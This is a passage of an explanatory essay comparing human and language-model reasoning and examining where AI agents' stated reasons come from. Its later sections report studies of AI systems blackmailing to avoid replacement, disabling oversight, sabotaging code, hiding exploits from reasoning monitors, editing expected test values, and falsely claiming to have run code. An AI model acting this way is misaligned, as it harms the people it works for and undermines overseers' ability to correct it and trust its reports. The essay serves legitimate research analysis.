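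The result in the third row is harder to dismiss. On two tasks, key presses alone, with no information about trees or points, were enough to outperform models designed for those tasks. The specialised models evidently miss regularities in how one choice follows another.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. The original Centaur paper does contain one result that a crude shortcut would not produce. In a study based on four economic games, participants predicted the moves of either a human player or an artificial one whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about the human players and 35% about the artificial ones, and the original participants had shown the same pattern. A predictor that used only those statistics should have done equally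 well on both, though Centaur could still be using a subtler shortcut.

Even perfect predictions would not show that Centaur chooses the way people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanism behind it. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, objects mainly that Centaur lacks a theory, but accepts that Psych-101 is valuable for training and testing models.

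### A gamble that most people refuse

Centaur learned from records of people's choices. A general-purpose model has to rely on what it has picked up about people from ordinary text, and this can lead it to overestimate how rational they are. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict and to simulate people's choices between gambles. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people always choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people had chosen.

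A gamble from Psych-101 shows how a person's choice can differ from the one that maximises expected value. One option pays 4 points with a probability of 80%, and the other pays 3 points for certain. The first has the higher expected value, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, but the participant chose the second.

Most people do the same. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 95 people this choice, with thousands of Israeli pounds in place of points, and 80% preferred the certain 3,000. They then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000, and 65% preferred the chance of 4,000.

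Even if people care less about the larger prize than its size suggests, the assumption of rationality fails for at least 45% of the respondents. If the smaller prize is worth 3 to someone and the larger one v, and she takes the certain prize, then 0.8v < 3, so v must be below 3.75. But 0.2v is then less than 0.25 × 3, so she should prefer the smaller prize again in the second choice. These respondents switched to the larger prize, so no value of v fits their choices.

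Adding random errors doesn't help either. If the values are average payoffs, the Boltzmann rule gives the first gamble a probability of at least one half unless β is negative, but only 20% of people took it. People seem to give certainty extra weight, and an observer has to include this in the model of how they choose.

Liu and colleagues also found that people tend to make a similar mistake about each other, assuming that others choose rationally. When models used a person's choices to infer what that person wanted, their inferences correlated closely with those of human observers. The models may have learned from text how people expect each other to behave. As in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment, agreement with human observers doesn't show that an inference is correct.

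The evidence about newer models is indirect. ICLR's *Game Reasoning in Humans and Machines*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, describes studies in which more than 1,000 people judged or played unfamiliar board games. Models that reason before answering generally came closer to people's judgements of the games than other models did, though notable differences remained. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, greatly overestimated how well real students would do in the chemistry study described below. Neither result involves gambles, so it is still unclear whether the models of 2026 expect people to maximise expected value.

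### People and models on the same 30 problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared the reasoning of people and language models. They wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Ten had a clear method and answer, ten required a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. People recruited online produced 1,346 transcripts by thinking aloud as they solved the problems. Fifteen language models produced another 450 by each writing out their reasoning once for every problem.

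GPT-4.1 then scored each transcript from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on 28 features, such as checking a step or working backwards from the goal. The researchers adjusted the scores for length, because longer transcripts contain more of every feature.

The models used every feature that people used, and 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' reasoning. Two were more common in people's reasoning: awareness of their circumstances and awareness of their own knowledge and limits. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer your messages. A participant considered why this hurt and whether the friendship met their needs. Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, reached the same diagnosis in more than twice as many words, but discussed the situation as something "the user" had described.

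Part of this difference comes from the setting, since the participant could imagine being the hurt friend, while the model was answering a request. People also leave well-practised steps out of what they say, as Ericsson and Simon found, so the transcripts probably understate how much reasoning people do.

The differences between right and wrong answers are more informative.

| Feature | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
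|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to correct a step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People tended to become incoherent when they were getting a problem wrong, and some remarked that they were bad at this kind of problem. The models were almost as coherent when they were wrong as when they were right, so a reader who judges their reasoning by its coherence will miss many failures. A lack of checking is a better warning sign, because the models did much less checking when their answers were wrong.

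People and models also responded differently to open-ended problems. Compared with problems that have a clear method, people talked slightly more about their goals and their own limits, while models did so less. Models also checked their work much less, while people checked theirs about as often. The researchers connect this to training on tasks whose answers a program can verify, which would teach a model to check its work mainly where there is a definite answer.

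These findings depend heavily on GPT-4.1, which both marked the features and graded the answers. For problems with no definite answer, the standard was a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the grading may have favoured answers that sound like a language model's. None of the 15 models had more than 70 billion parameters, so the findings might not hold for larger models.

### Students who know too much

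The models in that study solved problems in their own way. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to imitate beginners instead. They used 630 remarks from ten university students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. For each remark, they gave the model what the student had said just before and asked it for the student's next thought. In a second condition, they added the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

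The model wrote much longer and more elaborate remarks than the students. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model described a method for the whole problem. When a student asked for a second hint, the model explained the solution, which a student who needed the hint could hardly have done.

The researchers measured how close each remark was in meaning to what came before it, on a scale where 1 means the same. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than real students' remarks, and 0.44 higher when the model had the extra information. That information raised the similarity between the model's remarks and the students' only from 0.16 to 0.19.

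GPT-4.1 also had to predict whether each student would get the next step right.

| | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| What the students achieved | 36% |
| Prediction from the last remark | 69% |
| Prediction with the extra information | 83% |

When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, the model predicted success 42% of the time from the last remark alone, so some of the overconfidence came from the form of the question. But its yes-or-no predictions were right only 54% of the time, compared with 64% for always predicting failure.

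The evidence comes from only ten students and one subject, although a smaller model, WizardLM-2, showed the same tendencies. Borchers and colleagues also kept their instructions to the model short to see its default behaviour. A more detailed description of what beginners get wrong might have produced a more convincing student.

### Long reasoning about difficult sentences

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sentences that people find hard to understand and measured how much it wrote before answering a question about each. The comparison with people looks favourable for these sentences, but less so once easy ones are checked.

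The first kind was garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. A well-known example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where readers at first think the man hunted the deer. Each of the 114 garden-path sentences had a similar control sentence that did not mislead readers. The model typically wrote 200 to 300 more word fragments about the garden-path version. It also wrote more about sentences that people had misunderstood more often, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between the length of its reasoning and people's accuracy.

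Sentences of the second kind seem to make sense but don't, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did." In the control, "boys" replaces "John". Across 48 pairs, the model wrote an average of over 1,000 more fragments about the odd sentence than about its control. People also slow down when they read such sentences, so the same sentences appear to be difficult for both.

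But it also wrote far too much about the controls, the ordinary sentences in the second set. Its reasoning about them was most often around 1,000 fragments long, with another cluster at about 3,000. A fluent reader doesn't need several hundred words to understand that more girls than boys graduated. The model repeated whole phrases, went back and forth between answers, and debated at length whether a verb needed an object, which English speakers can tell without thinking about grammar.

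Ranking sentences by the length of the model's reasoning therefore gives roughly the same order as ranking them by how hard people find them. But this match on a single measure is little evidence that the model gets from the words to their meaning in the same way people do. Marjanović and colleagues suspect that the model is applying the explicit step-by-step reasoning that suits mathematics to a task that people do largely by expectation.

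### What published text leaves out

Much published text leaves out failed attempts, because writers set down their justification after they have reached a conclusion. A mathematics textbook, for example, prints only the proof that worked. Borchers and colleagues suggest that this explains why their simulated students' reasoning is so polished. A model trained on many worked solutions and few confused attempts will tend to produce worked solutions, even when asked to write as a confused student. Further training on answers that raters like probably makes the reasoning more polished still.

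The same bias could contribute to the assumption that people are rational. People who write about a choice usually give reasons for it. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, they may leave out influences they did not notice.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because textbooks contain nothing like DeepSeek-R1's loops. An earlier version of that model learned through reinforcement learning to write longer reasoning and reconsider its steps, without first being trained on examples of such reasoning. People also speak in fragments for reasons unrelated to publishing, such as forgetting a number, getting frustrated or losing their place, whereas a model can access everything in its prompt.

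Researchers could test how much the text matters by fine-tuning a model on think-aloud transcripts, as Borchers and colleagues recommend, and comparing it with new people on new problems. Some transcripts could come from Wurgaft and colleagues' recordings. If the model learned only to add "um" and "I'm not sure" to a worked solution, it would still make mistakes in different places from the people it was imitating.

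### Using a model in place of people

Before paying any participants, a researcher could use a model like Centaur to find out which of several experimental designs is likely to show a clear effect. She should first check whether the model's predictions depend on the feature she intends to vary. If it predicts almost the same choices after she removes the instructions, she can't use it to predict how people would respond to different instructions.

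Researchers can also use Centaur to find what their theories miss. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products with expert ratings. They started with a simple strategy and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not. In these cases, people had trusted the best expert over the majority. The researchers revised the strategy to give weight to both the best expert and the majority, and it then predicted choices about as well as Centaur did. Unlike Centaur, the revised strategy is also a plain description of how people might be choosing. They tested it on people's real choices, so the result doesn't depend on Centaur working like a human mind.

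A simulated participant's written reasoning is much less useful as evidence about people. GPT-4.1's simulated students already know the answers, so a designer who tested tutoring software on them would conclude that beginners need few hints.

The risks are greater when a model infers what someone wants, because it may then act on the inference. Suppose an AI financial assistant sees a client choose a guaranteed 3 over an 80% chance of 4. If it assumes that she maximises expected value, it may conclude that she misunderstood the odds and "correct" her choice, or that she has little interest in larger gains. It should also consider that she values certainty, and ask her.

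Developers can look for this error by testing an assistant on choices for which they have human data, but they need to include cases where people depart from expected value theory. A choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 3.5 would not reveal the error. The gamble is worth only 2.8 on average, so an assistant that understands people and one that only calculates expected value will both predict that people take the certain 3.

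## What training on human text does to an agent's reasons

A language model can write the reasons a chemistry student or a blackmailer would give, because its training text includes writing by and about many kinds of people. An evaluator who reads an agent's reasons therefore has to ask whose reasons they are, and whether the agent acted on them or only wrote what someone in its place might be expected to write.

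### How predicting text leads to modelling its author

A model trained to predict text never observes the people who wrote it. But a writer's beliefs and aims affect every sentence, so a model that infers them from the start of a document will predict the rest better. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they conflict. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

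A reader could infer the author's type with Bayes' rule. Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. If an article opens with a statement from the A set, a B-type author can't have written it, and an A-type author is twice as likely to have written it as an O-type author. The probability that the author is A-type is then 2/3. Each further statement from the A set doubles the odds, so after five in total the probability is 32/33.

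The network had learned something equivalent. Andreas could identify an article's type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth item. No reader could do better under these assumptions. When he set that internal state to its average over A-type articles, the network wrote A-type statements 89% of the time, so it was using its estimate of the author to choose what to write.

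The network as a whole believes neither set of statements. Andreas argues that the same is true of language models, whose beliefs and goals belong to whichever author they are representing. A model does not choose this author in advance. If it happens to write "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", it has to continue as an author who believes this would. Similarly, a reason that an agent writes early on, perhaps by chance, could shape its later reasoning.

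Real authors are harder to model, and Andreas presents the evidence from real text as partial. In one study he discusses, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

### How later training narrows the choice

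After this first stage, developers train the model to write the assistant's side of conversations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this as selecting and refining one persona, the Assistant, from the many the model can produce. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would respond that way.

Their account explains why training a model to put security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Someone who sabotages code unprompted is probably malicious, so the training makes the model more likely to take on a malicious character. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

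Marks and colleagues also cite a finding that a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o controlled emergent misalignment and was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports similar patterns that control other character traits.

The narrowing can be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes misaligned models that researchers trained further on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The more examples they used, the less the models misbehaved in standard tests. But the models still misbehaved when given a prompt about coding, even after the longest round of training.

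Later training also moves models away from typical human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found this in every model family, model size and kind of later training it examined. The effect was larger in newer models, although they resembled people more closely beforehand. An assistant may therefore give reasons that sound human while making choices that most people would not.

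### Four views of whose reasons these are

On the character view, the model is playing a role. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued for this in 2023, using a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies, because it never had one object in mind. Similarly, an assistant that says it wants to survive may be playing a character who would say so, so it is not clear that the goal is the model's own.

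Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as a reader does to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the network that produces the Assistant. They are unsure whether the character explains everything the system does. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals and use the character as a mask. At the other, it might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no goals of its own.

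They also consider a network that only chooses which character to play. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows nothing after 2020, and training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so an evaluator looking for a dishonest character would not find one, even though the system would be misleading its users.

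The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply Dennett's interpretationism to language models. On this view, a model has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a behavioural test of intention that fits this view. An agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

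An evaluator could test the coding agent that changed 10.50 to 10.49 in the same way, by telling it that the system will record a pass whatever the code returns. If the agent still edits the expected total, it was not doing so to obtain a pass. The result would not show whether the agent has a goal or is portraying someone who has one, since a skilled portrayal would also adapt to the new information. An interpretationist would reply that there is no further difference between the two.

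Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not genuine agents, because a genuine agent generates its own norms or goals and its own activity shapes it, and language models do not meet these conditions. This objection is about what models are, so an evaluator can accept it and still use goals to predict what a model will do.

On the learned-strategy view, reinforcement learning increasingly replaces the reasons a model learned from text with whatever earned reward. Marks and colleagues note that randomly initialized networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. A model with such goals might still explain itself in human terms.

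Sceptics argue that evaluators read human motives into text. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, who worked with another chimpanzee, Nim, documented every interaction instead of only the impressive ones, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but just repeated a demand for an orange.

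Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in AI research, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one study they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, adding "Nothing else matters". When the model then took unethical actions, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, the researchers counted this as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk, however, and point out that training text is full of human schemes, which a model could copy.

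Each view makes a prediction that the others do not share.

| View | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Character | Changing the agent's name or what it has read about itself changes its conduct, even if the task and rewards stay the same |
| Interpretationist | A goal inferred in one setting predicts the agent's choices in very different settings, under any name |
| Learned strategy | With more reinforcement learning, conduct follows what training rewarded, even where no character in human text would act that way |
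| Sceptical | Most signs of human-like motives disappear with neutral prompts, proper controls and judges who don't know what the researchers hope to find |

### Where the blackmail came from

In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed that an AI system about to be replaced had resorted to blackmail in its tests because of "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Palat, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The company added that its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

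Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind this claim in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations for the behaviour: safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training on other tasks might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third. Safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model given tools and a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned from text about how an AI would behave.

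In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The character view predicts this, because only the name had changed. But the model still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so leaving the Claude character can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on about 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set that also included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

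This shows that text about AI can reduce blackmail, but not that such text caused it. The original model could have learned to blackmail from stories about people. The researchers also don't know which features of the stories reduced blackmail, since many of them also showed characters managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations.

The case against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning was not to blame, since behaviour improved during it. But they used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so the result is only weak evidence about whether training on coding or other work contributed.

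They then compared several sets of training examples on Claude Sonnet 4, using the average of three tests.

| What the added examples contained | Misaligned actions afterwards |
|---|---|
| No added examples | 22% |
| An AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI declining them and discussing its values | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

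The advice examples never put the AI itself in a dilemma, yet they worked as well as the best set of temptation examples, which used 28 times as much text. An interpretationist could take this as evidence that a general aim, such as staying within legitimate rules, governs both the model's advice and its actions.

Other results are evidence against such a general aim. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on temptations much like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Palat reports that Haiku 4.5 scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Anthropic had trained that model on similar temptations too. An evaluator who inferred a general respect for rules from either model's score would probably have been too optimistic.

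Stories about evil machines also don't explain other misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that newer models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and coached whistleblowers, the last of which is hardly typical of a fictional machine that wants to survive.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

Researchers can test the claim more directly by changing the text about AI in a model's training data from the start. In a 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Alex Turner raised the possibility that such text makes models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models from scratch on different text. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented documents in which AIs behaved badly or well, making up about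 1% of the text.

The models then answered thousands of questions, each offering one acceptable and one misaligned action. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
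| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, and examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than examples of bad behaviour. But the model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time in the covered situations, so other text or other causes must account for much of the behaviour. A model choosing at random would do so 50% of the time, so the 45% rate for ordinary text may reflect near-random choice as much as a learned expectation that AIs behave badly.

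Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good AIs. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The further training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

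OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added that step. The company trained models about the size of o4-mini on some of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave them reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On questions like those in the table, the model trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

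In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both behaved better than a model trained on neither. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation, because if stories about bad AIs cause blackmail, training on more of them should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the models.

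OpenAI's results also seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the two experiments used different documents, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. Together, the results suggest that the effects of training a model on documents about AI can last if later training supports them, but may not survive training that rewards other things.

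AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that such text is unlikely to be a major cause of models' behaviour in practice. In an experiment it discusses, added documents made a model more likely to exploit its scoring system, but almost any later training aimed at behaviour greatly reduced this tendency. The coding prompts in *Conditional misalignment* suggest that the tendency may not stay low in every context. Early training text can also affect how far the effects of later bad training spread. Using an artificial dataset, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the spread to other areas roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%, when the early text contained more misaligned responses, but only on the hardest task.

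### What reinforcement learning does to stated reasons

Reinforcement learning can change the language a model reasons in. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 trained without worked examples, mixed languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded its models for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read but performance fell slightly. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3's reasoning used words such as "watchers" and "disclaim" in unusual ways. People would be unlikely to write this way, so these changes support the learned-strategy view, at least for the wording.

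Training can also change which reasons a model states. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which developers monitored models' reasoning to stop the models from exploiting their tasks, and the models became less likely to reveal such exploits in their reasoning. One explanation is that training makes a sentence less common if it lowers reward, whether or not the plan behind it has changed. This is simpler than saying, as other researchers did, that the models were hiding their true intentions.

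In the blackmail test, models typically cited their assigned goal and called blackmail an "ethical gray area". After training on the advice examples, a model listed five options and concluded that the company had a right to replace it. Its stated reasoning and its conduct both improved. But the training taught it to write this way as well as to give this kind of advice, so the transcript alone cannot show that the improved reasoning caused the improved conduct.

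Later training can also create a preference that appears even when the model is not writing the character's words. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user said they would flip a coin, then ask for a harmless probability calculation if it landed heads or a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model's next step was to write the result of the toss, and it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. It showed the same bias across 50 versions of the message. Before later training, the model usually gave the two results about the same probability.

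This experiment has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and it does not rely on interpreting what the model said about itself. It counts against the strongest sceptical view, that there is nothing behind the words to measure. It also fits poorly with a strict version of the character view, because the model was writing the user's part. Still, a learned aversion to text about poisoning would be enough to produce the bias, even if the model does not want anything in the way a person does.

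The evidence does not show that learned strategies have largely replaced borrowed characters. Marks and colleagues did not measure how useful the persona account is, but their impression is that it did not become less useful in 2025, although developers greatly increased later training that year. They expect that it could become less useful as training grows. In OpenAI's experiment, behaviour in most of the chat tests improved during reinforcement learning, even though the training did not reward safety.

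### Why a human-sounding reason is weak evidence

Some reasons that models give can only have come from human text. Marks and colleagues report that o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop and blamed an error on miscopying a number from the screen. A person might well make that mistake, but o3 had no laptop. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about keeping its goal secret, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged such a goal. Text about games may even explain why an agent kept collecting the useless key.

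An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much she can learn from an agent's stated reason. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a wish to survive drove an agent's blackmail, and that an agent with this wish mentions survival in 60% of runs. If agents without the wish mentioned it in only 5% of runs, a single mention would raise her probability from 50% to 92%. But an agent trained on many stories about threatened machines may mention survival in 50% of runs without having the wish, in which case a mention raises her probability only to 55%.

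The remark may still help her predict what the agent will do, because a model that starts to write as a threatened machine may go on to act like one. To find out what caused the blackmail, she has to change the scenario. She could remove the threat of erasure, or rename the agent to test whether the character matters.
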